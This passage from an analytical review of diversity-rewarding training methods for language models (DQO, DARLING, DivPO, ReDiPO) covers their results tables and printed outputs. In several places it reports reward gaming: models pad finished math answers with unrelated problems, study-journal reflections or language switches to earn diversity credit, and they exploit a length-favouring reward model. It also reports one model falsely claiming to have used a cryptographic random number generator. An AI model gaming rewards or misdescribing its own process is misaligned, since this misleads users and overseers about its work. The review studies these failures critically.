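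Chen and colleagues report that scoring the whole response with a reward model removed the problem. They list the need for a reward model as a limitation, because researchers often prefer outcome checks for mathematics. The solution also depends on which additions the reward model penalises. It will penalise an unrelated exam question, but may not penalise, or may even reward, a longer explanation, an extra check of the result or a friendlier introduction, all of which can change the response's embedding.

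Other methods would stop only some of this. The padded answer about Gretchen would pass the quality gate in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, though that method's cap would limit the reward for padding. The method in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses the same embedding model as DQO and deducts points for excessive length, the wrong language and formatting errors. A length penalty addresses padding more directly, if the padding is long enough to trigger it.

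Among the traces discussed so far, text that continues after a finished answer would be the easiest for an outsider to spot, because it could appear on any arithmetic prompt and a reader can notice it without an embedding model. But it is also the sort of fault that developers notice before releasing a model, and base models without diversity training can produce it too.

### Turning up the pressure

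A reward model does not protect quality at every setting. Chen and colleagues tested replacing the identity matrix $I$ in DQO's formula with $0.5I$ or $0.1I$, which greatly increases the reward for being different. With a weight of 0.1, an answer that copies the other three gets log 0.132, or −2.02, and one perpendicular to them gets log 1.1, or 0.10. The difference is 2.12, compared with 0.47 at the standard setting.

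Sorting the Dolly results by $\alpha$ times this difference puts them in a fairly clear order. Distinct-4 is the share of four-word sequences in ten answers that are unique, and quality is the reward model's average score.

| $\alpha$ | Identity weight | Value of being fully different | Distinct-4 | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 6.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 6.31 |
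| 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 6.56 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 6.72 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 6.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 0.84 | 6.04 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.12 | 0.96 | 3.44 |

Up to a value of about 0.9, word-level diversity rises with little or no loss of quality. At 2.12, nearly every four-word sequence is unique, and mean quality has fallen by almost half. The best of ten answers scores 6.38 on average, slightly below a typical single answer at the standard setting, so the model has lost its good answers as well as adding bad ones. Judged by distinct-4 alone, it would still be the most successful model in the table. It is unclear from the scores whether the bad answers were off topic, garbled or merely strange.

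The same change did less damage on GSM8K. With $\alpha = 1$ and an identity weight of 0.1, distinct-4 rose from 0.42 to 0.79 while accuracy fell from 76.3% to 73.3%. Also doubling $\alpha$ reduced accuracy to 63.5%.

### What the ordinary gains consist of

At the standard setting, DQO appears to increase variety without lowering quality. The table compares it with the quality-only twins on the two tasks for which Chen and colleagues give the fullest results. Quality is the reward model's score for Dolly and the percentage of problems solved for GSM8K.

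| Task and training | Distinct-4 | Quality of one answer | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, PPO | 0.64 | 5.65 | 8.39 |
| Dolly, DQO | 0.69 | 5.92 | 8.74 |
| GSM8K, GRPO | 0.32 | 76.8 | 87.9 |
| GSM8K, DQO | 0.42 | 76.3 | 91.2 |

Two other training methods, one favouring unlikely solutions and one favouring higher entropy, each did well on one of these tasks and poorly on the other. When Chen and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, DQO also kept a better balance between quality and diversity than its twin, so raising the twin's sampling temperature does not reproduce the gain.

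The improvement in quality on Dolly is doubtful. DQO's mean score is 5.92 in the comparison with PPO, but the same setting scores 6.56 in the tests of the identity weight. This unexplained difference of 0.64 is more than twice DQO's advantage over PPO. The gain in the best of ten arithmetic answers is more convincing evidence of useful variety, because the ten attempts together solve more problems even though a single attempt is no more reliable.

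There is also good evidence that the diversity term causes the extra word-level variety on GSM8K. As $\alpha$ rises from 0.5 to 5, distinct-4 rises steadily from 0.33 to 0.62, with no loss of accuracy. But with groups of two, distinct-4 was 0.40, clearly above GRPO's 0.32, even though, by Gao and colleagues' argument, DQO's diversity credit should cancel in a pair. Either the trainer handled the average differently or some of the improvement came from ordinary variation between runs.

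People noticed the added variety. Chen and colleagues took 18 prompts from the four tasks and showed human raters four answers from each model, in random order. The raters gave a score from 0 to 1, where higher meant that DQO's answers were more diverse, but did not have to say what varied. They rated DQO as more diverse on 17 prompts and tied on the other, with an average score of 0.66. GPT-4o-mini, which judged the same answers, gave an average of 0.67. Chen and colleagues describe the two sets of scores as highly correlated, but the correlation between the published numbers is only about 0.41. GPT-4o-mini's scores therefore indicate fairly well which model is more varied overall, but poorly how much more varied it is on a particular prompt.

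GPT-4o-mini's written comments give some idea of how DQO's responses differed. On arithmetic, it rated GRPO's diversity at 0.2 and DQO's at 0.5. Its comments describe DQO's solutions as having "distinct steps and strategies", but the examples are solutions that use labelled steps and solutions that begin by naming an unknown quantity. On Dolly, the favourable comments about DQO concern lists, formatting and touches of humour. These differences are real, and some readers will welcome them, but a model can produce many of them without changing the content.

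GSM8K may offer little room for deeper differences between solutions. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* reports that only 9 of its 1,319 test problems passed a filter for problems with at least three distinct solution methods that a small model could carry out. The filter also removed problems with short solutions, so the true number is probably higher, but most variation on GSM8K must still come from how a solution is written. The paper also reports that changing the notation, for example from $y = mx + b$ to $mx - y + b = 0$, could push two versions of one method further apart in embedding space than two different methods.

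The researchers also used DQO to train Qwen2.5 base models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on harder mathematics, with eight answers per group. GPT-5.2 sorted correct solutions by strategy, and the researchers estimated how many strategies would appear among 16 correct solutions to one problem. GPT-5.2's sorting matched human labels for 85% of a separate set of solution pairs.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | DQO |
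|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2.30 | 1.79 | 1.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.96 | 1.76 | 1.51 |

DQO did not restore the lost strategies. On the smaller model, its slight lead over GRPO disappeared when the researchers repeated the training three times: DQO averaged 1.69 strategies and GRPO 1.71. After twice as much training, DQO kept more strategies than GRPO (1.59 against 1.45) but solved fewer olympiad problems (25.9% against 31.4%). The drop on the 7B model comes from a single run and may be partly chance. Even so, these conditions gave a reward for spread in meaning its best chance of producing different methods, and it produced no more than ordinary training did.

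The keyword stories are closer to DQO's intended use. GPT-4o-mini, the judge, scored DQO at 0.8 for diversity and PPO at 0.4. It noted that most of PPO's stories opened in much the same way, with an older woman pausing. DQO's stories had new names, professions and backgrounds, but the judge described their shared structure as "retired individuals reflecting on their past". The older protagonist therefore can't be a trace of DQO, since PPO's stories had one too. DQO seems to have changed the cast, with a new name and a former career for each story. A reward can easily encourage this kind of change. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, for instance, rewards variation in four things, including named entities such as the main characters, so another retired narrator with a new name would earn at least part of the reward.

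## Rewarding distinct meanings: random numbers, wallets and competition mathematics (DARLING)

DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning), the cluster-share method that Li and colleagues developed at Meta, takes its definition of difference from *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025). This benchmark of open-ended prompts counts two answers as different if someone who has read one would probably benefit from reading the other. A story that keeps the same plot and changes only the characters' names fails that test, so it should earn no diversity reward. A second reason to buy a wallet from the same shop might pass, and the outputs that Li and colleagues print include several repeated answers with new reasons.

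### A classifier that is right about four times in five

Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand, trained a small language model on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100. It agreed with the human labels on 79% of the test pairs, although an appendix gives 71%. This classifier accepted only 512 tokens, so Li and colleagues used the same labels to train another that accepts up to 8,192. It scored 78%. With 100 test pairs, the margin of error is about plus or minus 8 points, so the results don't show that either classifier is more accurate. Li and colleagues also tried GPT-4o and o1-mini as judges, but both matched the human labels less often.

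Errors at this rate distort the benchmark's main score, the number of semantic clusters among ten answers to the same prompt. The scoring program compares each new answer with a random member of each existing cluster and starts a new cluster if none matches. If the classifier got a fifth of these comparisons wrong at random, ten equivalent answers would form 2.0 clusters on average, and ten completely different answers would form 5.5. Real errors are not random, since classifiers rarely misjudge near-identical texts, and one small Llama model scores 6.74, above the 5.5 average for completely different answers. Still, a model that scores 2 may have given the same answer ten times, and a score of 5 doesn't mean that half the answers were repeats.

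### Why multiply?

Li and colleagues multiply quality by diversity because the two scores have different scales. In a sum, whichever score varies more would dominate unless someone tuned the weights. A product needs no weights, and an answer with zero quality earns nothing however unusual it is. In mathematics, where a checker gives 1 or 0, only correct answers are therefore rewarded for diversity.

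The protection is weaker with graded scores. If seven of eight shop recommendations are for Amazon and one is for Fossil, each Amazon answer differs from only one of the other seven, so it earns a seventh of its quality score, while the Fossil answer earns all of its score. The Fossil answer therefore gets a higher reward if its quality score is more than a seventh of an Amazon answer's. Multiplying quality by diversity also requires positive quality scores. If every answer scored below zero, it would reward answers for being alike.

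Once the two scores are on a common scale, adding them works almost as well as multiplying them, so the choice seems to be mostly a matter of convenience. Li and colleagues found 5.23 distinct answers out of ten with addition and 5.49 with multiplication. Addition scored about two points lower on one test of quality and about the same on another.

### More variety, and a fairer twin

In the main experiments, Li and colleagues trained two of Meta's assistant models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They used an open reward model called Athene-RM-8B. The table gives results for the smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. The general win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to a reference answer on AlpacaEval, corrected for length. The creative win rate is a similar measure for the creative-writing prompts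 in ArenaHard.

| Training | Distinct answers in ten | General win rate | Creative win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 5.28 | 31.9% | 7.1% |
| GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% | 61.1% |
| GRPO, no division by standard deviation | 2.28 | 52.6% | 68.1% |
| DARLING, with the division | 3.35 | 51.6% | 69.7% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 68.8% |

Quality-only training cut the number of distinct answers by 61%, while DARLING slightly increased it and produced higher win rates. But besides adding the diversity reward to GRPO, Li and colleagues stopped dividing each advantage by the group's standard deviation, because the division magnifies tiny, noisy differences between rewards. The fairest quality-only baseline is therefore GRPO without the division.

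Compared with that twin, the gain in variety is still large, from 2.28 to 5.49, but most of the gain in quality disappears. DARLING's lead shrinks from 6.4 points to 2.6 in the general win rate and from 7.7 points to 0.7 in creative writing, the latter well within the margin of error. On EQ-Bench, a creative-writing contest judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DARLING was rated 905 and ordinary GRPO 659. Li and colleagues give no EQ-Bench rating for the fairer twin, so the change to the advantage could explain some of that gap too.

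Sampling temperature does not explain the extra variety. Li and colleagues sampled the DARLING and GRPO models at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, and DARLING had a better combination of quality and variety at both model sizes.

A more serious problem is that the reward and the benchmark rely on classifiers trained on the same human labels. If the labellers counted a new reason as a new answer, a model that learns to vary its reasons will earn more reward and also score better on the benchmark. Someone has to read the answers to tell whether the model is recommending more shops or just varying its reasons, since either would raise the number of distinct answers.

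### Amazon, 53 and the quokka

Li and colleagues print four answers to each of three short requests, from the 70-billion-parameter model before and after DARLING training. On the whole benchmark, DARLING raised this model's score from 2.95 distinct answers to 4.26, while ordinary GRPO lowered it to 2.31.

| Request | Before training | After DARLING |
|---|---|---|
| One shop for a leather wallet | Amazon, four times | Fossil, Bellroy, Coach, Bellroy |
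| A number between 1 and 100 | 53, four times | 53, 73, 67, 53 |
| A random animal | Quokka, four times | Axolotl, quokka, quokka, narwhal |

DARLING changed the text around the answers a great deal, but it also changed the answers themselves. In each case the model went from one answer to three, though in two of the three cases the original answer still makes up half of the responses.

In the shop prompt, the user asks for a single suggestion without the reasoning. After training, the model's replies grew from one word to between 29 and 60 words. Two of them recommend Bellroy, one for the card slots and slim design and the other for the photographs and the details about tanning. Li and colleagues describe these two as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ. That fits the definition behind the classifier, but a user who wanted only a shop's name would get the same name twice, along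 with an explanation they had asked the model to leave out.

The printed excerpt from a story by the 8-billion-parameter DARLING model also departs from its instructions. The prompt asks for a first-person narrator, but the excerpt calls her "she".

Three of the four answers falsely attribute the number to a cryptographically strong pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output is practically impossible to predict. The model had no such program to call. The software that samples tokens does use pseudorandom numbers, but it draws from the model's own probabilities, which evidently favour 53. A fair generator would produce at least two 53s in four draws only about once in 1,700 attempts. One answer adds that statistical tests could not tell 67 from a truly random draw, which is meaningless because no test can judge randomness from a single number.

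The number 73 is not a particularly unusual choice either. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of number choices by language models, cites earlier work in which 37, 47 and 73 were the most common choices between 1 and 100. In its own tests, 73 was the most common answer in 6 of 33 combinations of assistant model and test condition. DARLING may have moved some of the probability from this model's usual number to one that other models often choose.

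One of the two quokka answers gives only the name and a remark that quokkas are more than photogenic. The other also describes where quokkas live, but wrongly places the main population on "nearby" Bald Island and the mainland. Rottnest Island has the largest population, and Bald Island is hundreds of kilometres from it. A model that must say something new about the same animal has more chances to make mistakes.

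People vary their answers differently. Asked about the best car to get in 2023, eight *NoveltyBench* researchers named eight different cars, and seven gave no reason. If the aim is to recover natural variety on such questions, most of the variety should be in the choice itself.

The explanations also share stock phrases. Five of the twelve DARLING answers, including at least one to each request, use "not just" or "not only" to suggest that there is more to the choice than the obvious. The reasons for Fossil and for one of the Bellroy recommendations both begin with "They specialize in leather goods". A phrase that recurs across wallets, numbers and animals is closer to a signature than a preference for Bellroy would be. However, Li and colleagues selected these twelve answers, and the untrained model's answers were mostly too short to contain such a phrase.

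### Which reward produced the reasons?

The printed examples compare DARLING with the model before training, so the quality reward could have caused any difference they show except, perhaps, the wider choice of answers. There is good evidence that this reward encourages length. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on WildChat prompts with the same reward model, Athene-RM-8B, and no diversity reward. Answers generally grew longer during training because Athene-RM-8B tends to score longer answers higher and the trained model learned to exploit this.

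Li and colleagues' own results also suggest that most of the extra length would have appeared without the diversity reward. AlpacaEval gives win rates with and without a correction for length, and a higher uncorrected rate suggests that a model is benefiting from long answers. The uncorrected rate is higher by 0.7 points for the untrained model, 8.6 for GRPO without the division and 10.2 for DARLING. This is an indirect measure, and the figures come from the smaller model.

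Language models also repeated the same answer in varied wording before DARLING. Zhang and colleagues print five GPT-4o answers to the question about cars, and all five recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in slightly different words. When they asked for a name for a grey filly, three of the five suggestions were Silver Mist or Silvermist, with varying remarks about her coat. Any model that explains its answer will vary the explanation somewhat when sampled at random.

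So the length probably comes mainly from the quality reward. The diversity reward might still have made the reasons more varied, since a classifier that counts new reasons as new answers would encourage that. Either reward could have caused the false claim about a number generator. The claim makes an answer sound more authoritative, which may raise its score from the reward model, and it adds something to the answer besides "53".

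A fairly simple comparison would settle this. Researchers could train a twin of the 70-billion-parameter model with the same prompts and reward model, but without the division or the diversity reward, and repeat both kinds of training several times. They could then draw a hundred answers to each request from every model, count the shops, numbers and animals separately from the surrounding text, and measure how long and how varied the reasons are. If the twin answers "Amazon" and adds forty words of reasons that vary between answers, the diversity reward is responsible only for the new shops. If the twin's reasons are long but nearly identical, the diversity reward probably caused their variety. A third model, rewarded for diversity only in the bare answer, would show whether rewarding different reasons limits the variety of shops.

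Two easier tests need no training. Researchers could check whether the classifier separates two answers of "53" with different explanations. They could also use Athene-RM-8B to score the same number with and without the claim about a generator. Li and colleagues had already trained a GRPO version of the larger model, so just printing its answers beside DARLING's would have ruled out some explanations.

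*Forty Shades of Blue* offers some outside evidence because it trained a different model, Qwen3-8B, with DARLING as a comparison for its own method. After training with Li and colleagues' WildChat recipe, the average embedding distance between answers to the *NoveltyBench* prompts rose from 0.224 to 0.335. But diversity fell slightly, from 0.493 to 0.480, when measured by a separate classifier trained to detect whether two answers differ in content, and the quality score fell from 4.58 to 4.00. More varied wording around similar content would produce this combination.

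Other explanations are possible, and the result depends on the training prompts. When the researchers trained DARLING on their own mixture of prompts, embedding distance rose to 0.281, the classifier's score to 0.513 and quality to 5.24. Neither comparison includes a model trained on the same prompts with only the quality reward. Researchers also have less reason to tune a competing method carefully than their own.

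### Self-reflections after a correct answer

Li and colleagues needed a different classifier for competition mathematics. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to label whether pairs of solutions used different strategies, then trained a smaller model on those labels. The smaller model's labels matched the larger one's on 89% of 200 new pairs. This figure measures agreement between the models, not agreement with mathematicians. The labelling instructions also defined difference broadly, so two solutions with the same general approach could count as different if they diverged at an important intermediate step.

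To check whether a classifier was necessary, they trained another version that rewarded unusual word sequences. Its diversity score was the share of an answer's four-word sequences (4-grams) that appeared in no other answer in the group. They multiplied this score by the quality reward as before, so wrong solutions still earned nothing.

A model can easily raise this score for a correct solution by continuing to write after the answer. Suppose the solution contains 200 word sequences, 60 of which are unique in the group, for a score of 0.30. If the model adds another 200 sequences that no other answer contains, the score becomes 260/400, or 0.65, and the reward more than doubles with no change to the mathematics.

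Li and colleagues report that the trained model often did something like this, by switching to another language or adding reflections on the difficulty of the problem. In their example, the model reaches a final answer of 8 for a problem in three-dimensional geometry and then writes what looks like a student's study journal. The journal has separate headings for what was confusing, what was learned, and what similar problems to expect. It ends by rating the difficulty of the problem and the model's own readiness for a school competition. The DQO model also padded its answers, but with unrelated problems.

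The incentive clearly suggests that the word-sequence reward causes this padding but, as with DQO, there are no figures for how often it appears in the trained model or in an otherwise identical model rewarded only for quality. The printed example is therefore better evidence of what the padding looks like than of how much of it the reward caused.

The quality gate did not prevent the padding, which complicates a finding in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*. In that paper, rewarding diversity in wrong answers, or in all answers, made responses much longer and lowered test scores, and restricting the reward to correct answers controlled the problem. Li and colleagues' model, however, padded its correct answers. Whether a model pads correct answers may depend on how the diversity score treats text after the answer.

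Li and colleagues tested the models on four sets of competition problems. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@128 is the chance that at least one of 128 attempts is. The figures are for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, averaged over the four sets.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 14.3% | 50.2% |
| GRPO | 23.4% | 53.4% |
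| GRPO with the 4-gram reward | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| DARLING | 26.9% | 61.0% |

The 4-gram reward made single attempts slightly less accurate and improved the chance of success in 128 attempts by only one point. Three of the four test sets contain just 30 problems each, so neither difference means much. The result does show that rewarding new wording added little useful variety in mathematics. On general prompts the same kind of reward did better, raising the number of distinct answers from the twin's 2.28 to 3.59, still far below DARLING's 5.49.

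DARLING's gain is harder to dismiss. On the largest test set, which has 675 olympiad problems, DARLING raised pass@1 from 42.3% to 45.5% and pass@128 from 70.4% to 74.4%. The average pass@128 of a 14-billion-parameter model also rose, from 60.0% to 70.2%. The model's scores on the individual test sets imply a gain of 3.9 points in pass@1, although the paper's text gives 1.9. Removing the division makes almost no difference to GRPO in mathematics, so the comparison with ordinary GRPO is fair here.

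Multiplying the reward by diversity also changes which problems the model learns from, so better results over 128 attempts don't necessarily mean that it learned several methods for each problem. On an easy problem, seven of eight attempts might be correct and use the same method, while the eighth is wrong and uses another. Each correct solution then differs from only one of the other seven attempts, so it earns 1/7 instead of 1. Without the division, every advantage in this group shrinks to a seventh of its value under GRPO. On a hard problem with one correct attempt and seven wrong ones that all differ from it, the correct solution earns the full reward and the advantages don't shrink.

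DARLING therefore shifts training towards hard problems, where additional attempts help more. That could raise pass@128 even if the model learned only one way to solve each problem. A control could weaken the updates on easy problems by the same amount, regardless of whether the solutions differ. If DARLING still achieved a higher pass@128 than this control, the variety of its solutions would be the more likely reason.

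## Preferring rare good answers: invented personas and stories (DivPO and its relatives)

DivPO (diverse preference optimisation), described by Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, rewards diversity through the choice of DPO's preference pairs. Each pair has a rare good answer as the preferred one and a common poor answer as the rejected one.

### How DivPO picks a pair

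The model writes a pool of answers to a prompt, and a quality reward scores them. The trainer then forms a good group from the answers that score near the top of the range and a poor group from those that score near the bottom. A setting called ρ determines how near they must be. If the scores run from 0.10 to 0.20 and ρ is 30%, the good group contains the answers that score at least 0.17 and the poor group those that score at most 0.13. The trainer takes the most diverse answer from the good group and the least diverse from the poor group, and an ordinary DPO update makes the first more likely relative to the second. With ρ at zero, this is DPO on the best and worst answers.

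Lanchantin and colleagues tried three measures of an answer's diversity: how unlikely the model was to write it, how rare the answer's words are within the group, and whether another language model picked it as the most unusual.

Their first task asked for a random person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a data format called JSON. A valid answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Since all valid answers tie, the same answers make up both groups, and the pair differs only in rarity. In the word-frequency version, the trainer picks one of the three attributes at random and counts how often each value occurs. Here is an invented pool of six:

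| Answer | Name | City | Occupation | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Astrid | Oslo | botanist | yes |
| 2 | Astrid | Lisbon | botanist | yes |
| 3 | Astrid | Oslo | baker | yes |
| 4 | Mateo | Oslo | botanist | yes |
| 5 | Astrid | Oslo | botanist | yes |
| 6 | Zora | Quito | diver | no, chatty sentence before the JSON |

If the trainer picks the name, Mateo beats one of the four valid Astrids. If it picks the city, answer 2 wins because of Lisbon, and if it picks the occupation, answer 3 wins because of the baker. Answers 2 and 3 are both Astrids, and the update applies to the whole text, including the name. If the trainer breaks ties at random, then in every six pairs Astrid wins four times and loses five times on average, while Mateo wins twice and loses once. Training therefore still shifts the model from Astrid towards Mateo, but more slowly than you would expect from the name count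 alone.

Zora (answer 6) has the rarest value in every column but isn't counted because the answer is invalid. The trainer adds separate pairs that prefer a random valid answer to a random invalid one, so answer 6 can only appear as the rejected answer.

### Five thousand first names

Lanchantin and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used the same prompt for training and testing. They drew 10,000 personas from each model and divided the number of different values by the number of valid answers. Their DPO baseline learned only to prefer valid answers to invalid ones, so it is a good quality-only control. Offline training uses pairs from a fixed set of answers, while online training draws new answers at every step.

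| Model | Different names | Different cities | Different occupations | Average | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.5% | 13.8% | 27.9% | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO, offline | 23.0% | 10.4% | 27.9% | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| DivPO by frequency, offline | 49.7% | 27.9% | 57.5% | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| DPO, online | 11.6% | 3.2% | 10.8% | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| DivPO by frequency, online | 52.0% | 45.4% | 65.0% | 54.1% | 99.8% |

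Lanchantin and colleagues report gains of up to 30% over the starting model and 46% over online DPO, both of which are percentage-point differences. Online DivPO's average is 2.2 times the starting model's and 6.3 times online DPO's. GPT-4o averaged 1.2%.

The comparison with the starting model understates the gain, because repeats accumulate as a sample grows and the starting model had fewer than half as many valid answers. It produced about 1,390 different names, while online DivPO produced about 5,190.

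This variety may not be natural. Online DivPO produced about 6,490 different occupations, whereas the United States government's standard classification has 867 detailed ones, so many must be narrow specialities or new wordings of the same job. Ten thousand real people would probably share names and birthplaces more often than these personas do. The count of different birthplaces also doesn't distinguish real cities from invented ones.

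A large number of different names could also hide a new favourite. With 5,190 different names in 9,980 valid answers, a single name could still make up 48% of them, so the frequency plots are more informative than the totals. The starting model named more than 10% of its personas Astrid, and the model trained with DPO also relied on a few names. Lanchantin and colleagues describe DivPO's most common values as much more evenly spread, which is evidence against a new favourite like Astrid, or like Budapest, which DQO's model came to favour. Milder favourites may remain, and only repeated training runs would show whether DivPO causes them or they arise by chance.

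### Ominous, omniscient and perspicacious

In the second task, the model listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. Lanchantin and colleagues trained on 5,000 titles, tested on 1,000 others and drew 16 answers (80 words) per title. A reward model scored the answers' quality. The results below use the model's own probabilities to measure diversity. The win rate is how often the reward model scored an answer above the starting model's.

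| Training | Different words per title | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 47.8 | – |
| DPO | 31.1 | 84% |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 34.3 | 84% |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 54.3 | 68% |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 72.1 | 40% |

The paper's headline figure, a 74.6% increase in story diversity, compares 54.3 with 31.1. It therefore describes lists of keywords, not stories.

One printed example suggests what the new words are like. For "The Eyes of the World", DPO used "witness" 11 times and "global" 10 times. DivPO's most frequent words were "omniscient" (5 uses) and "ominous" (4), and its lists also contain "perspicacious", "inscrutable" and "ennui". Words about mystery or prophecy, such as "enigmatic" and "omens", make up 17 of DivPO's 80 words and 2 of DPO's.

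The average word is also longer, at 8.5 letters against 7.4, perhaps partly because the selection rule adds up the log probabilities of an answer's tokens. Rare long words often take several tokens, each of which lowers the total, so a list of ornate words scores as more diverse than a list of short ones. If long, portentous words also appeared across unrelated titles, they would be a good candidate for a signature.

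For the full stories, the trained model supplied only lists of keywords, and the starting model wrote a paragraph around each list. Sixteen stories based on DivPO's keywords (ρ = 30%) contained 814 different words on average, compared with 708 for DPO's, and had a slightly lower quality score. Two of the four printed DivPO stories about "The City of Lost Sounds" include a murmuration of starlings, which appears in none of the four DPO stories. In a later version of the paper, Lanchantin and colleagues also tested DivPO on general instructions and reported 46.2% more diversity than DPO and a 2.4% better win rate.

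### When a rare answer becomes common

A murmuration of starlings is an unusual image, but it stops being unusual if a model uses it in half its stories. This can happen because offline training measures rarity in a fixed pool, usually drawn from the starting model. Suppose that in this pool Astrid is six times as common as Mateo, so the trainer prefers Mateo. DPO's loss for the pair is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\text{odds of Mateo over Astrid now}}{\text{odds at the start}}\right)$$

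where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1 in DivPO. (This $\beta$ works in the opposite direction to the one in the formula for the ideal RLHF solution, so a smaller value allows larger changes.) The loss starts at 0.69. If the odds rise twentyfold, Mateo becomes more than three times as common as Astrid, but the loss has fallen only to 0.55. Training can reduce it further by making Mateo commoner still. The loss depends on the change in the odds since the start and never on whether Mateo is still rare.

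Online training should correct this. Once Mateo is the most common name in a new pool, it becomes the rejected answer and another name is preferred. Small updates should even out the frequencies, while large ones could make one name after another the most common.

The persona results seem to support this, since the frequency version averaged 54.1% online and 45.0% offline. But Lanchantin and colleagues selected the online model after 350 steps and the offline one after 100, so longer training could explain the difference. In the probability version, both models came from step 50, and online training made almost no difference (46.3% against 45.7%). Counting the most common names at regular intervals during training would show whether names that were once rare keep becoming more common offline and become less common again online.

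A word can also become common across prompts without dominating the answers to any one prompt. Suppose "maelstrom" appears in one of the 100 sampled answers for each of many titles. Because it is rare in every pool, the answers containing it could be preferred in thousands of training pairs, and the model might then suggest it for almost any story. Someone who read one answer per title would keep seeing the same word, even though each pool of answers looked varied.

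### Giving unusual human stories more weight

In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) changed how much each pair counts rather than which answers it contains. They used stories posted on Reddit in response to writing prompts, and took readers' upvotes as the measure of which story in a pair was better. They multiplied each pair's DPO loss by the winner's deviation, its average embedding distance from the other stories for that prompt.

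The method rescales the stories' deviations, which are their average distances from one another, so that the lowest is 0 and the total equals the number of stories. Four stories with average distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 get weights of 0, 0.57, 1.14 and 2.29. If the winning story is the most typical of the four, it has no effect on training. With only two stories, the distances are equal, as in GRPO groups of two, so both stories get a weight of 1 and the method reduces to ordinary DPO. At least half the training prompts had only two stories, so the diversity reward affected only the rest.

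The best model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, used both a meaning embedding and a style embedding, which is meant to capture whether two texts could have the same author. Its stories for a given prompt were nearly as varied in meaning as the human ones and slightly less varied in style. Much of this variety comes from the data, because ordinary DPO on the same Reddit stories already produced more variety than GPT-4o, even when GPT-4o was told to avoid its earlier plots and styles.

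Five of the paper's authors compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them. They read summaries of about 100 words written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they could judge plot but not style. They chose the deviation-weighted set as more diverse than GPT-4o's for all 50 prompts. They chose it over the DPO twin's set 62% of the time and chose the twin's set 26% of the time, but they agreed with one another little better than chance on that comparison (0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

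The printed summaries suggest that some of the extra variety comes from straying from the prompt. For a prompt about a teleporter that carries a risk of demonic possession, demons appear in all four GPT-4o stories, three of the four DPO stories and one of the four deviation-weighted stories. In the other three deviation-weighted stories, a couple argues over breakfast about teleporting, a man in a new body goes on holiday in Maui, and a businessman learns of a rival way to raise the dead. The weighting could cause this drift, since a story that ignores the prompt will often differ greatly from those that follow it. Reddit writers may also have a habit of drifting from the prompt, which the weighting only strengthens.

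### Rewriting the base model's ideas

DivPO can only choose among answers already in its pool. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) add answers from the base model, which still produces many answers that post-training has made rare. Their method, ReDiPO, draws 16 answers from the base model and 16 from the instruct model, the version trained to follow instructions. The instruct model is prompted to rewrite the base model's answers in its own style without changing their content. ReDiPO then removes unsafe and low-quality answers, pairs answers with similar reward scores, and prefers the one in each pair that is further from its nearest neighbour in embedding space.

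One author checked 30 rewrites per model. The rewrites kept the topic at least partly in 28 of 30 for OLMo, 26 for Llama and 21 for Qwen. Several of the Qwen base answers were empty or incoherent, so the instruct model had nothing to preserve.

The table shows the number of distinct answers in ten on *NoveltyBench*, the benchmark that Li and colleagues used for DARLING.

| Model | Base | Instruct | DPO | DivPO | ReDiPO |
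|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.17 | 5.23 | 7.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 3.67 | 4.97 | 7.42 |

There is good evidence that the preference for diversity caused the gain. When Samuel and colleagues chose OLMo's pairs at random from the same filtered answers, the score was only 5.76. Without the rewriting step, the score was 6.64, so most of the improvement does not depend on rewriting.

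DivPO's failure here is harder to explain, given its large gains on personas. The main cause may be how it measured diversity. This version of DivPO favoured answers with a low average probability per token, which can reward a common answer for being oddly worded. Its pairs also differ in quality as well as rarity, which could weaken the diversity signal, but this may matter less, since ReDiPO still scored 7.18 on OLMo when its pairs could differ freely in quality.

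Samuel and colleagues also retested deviation weighting on Qwen3-4B, using 5,500 of the Reddit prompts. The resulting model gave more distinct answers than the ReDiPO model (6.83 against 5.88), but it followed checkable formatting instructions 57% of the time, compared with 82% for ReDiPO. It also complied with 30% of harmful requests, against 7.5% for ReDiPO. The Reddit stories, rather than the weighting, could be responsible, since the comparison doesn't include ordinary DPO on those stories.

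### Glimmer, gloom and broken glass

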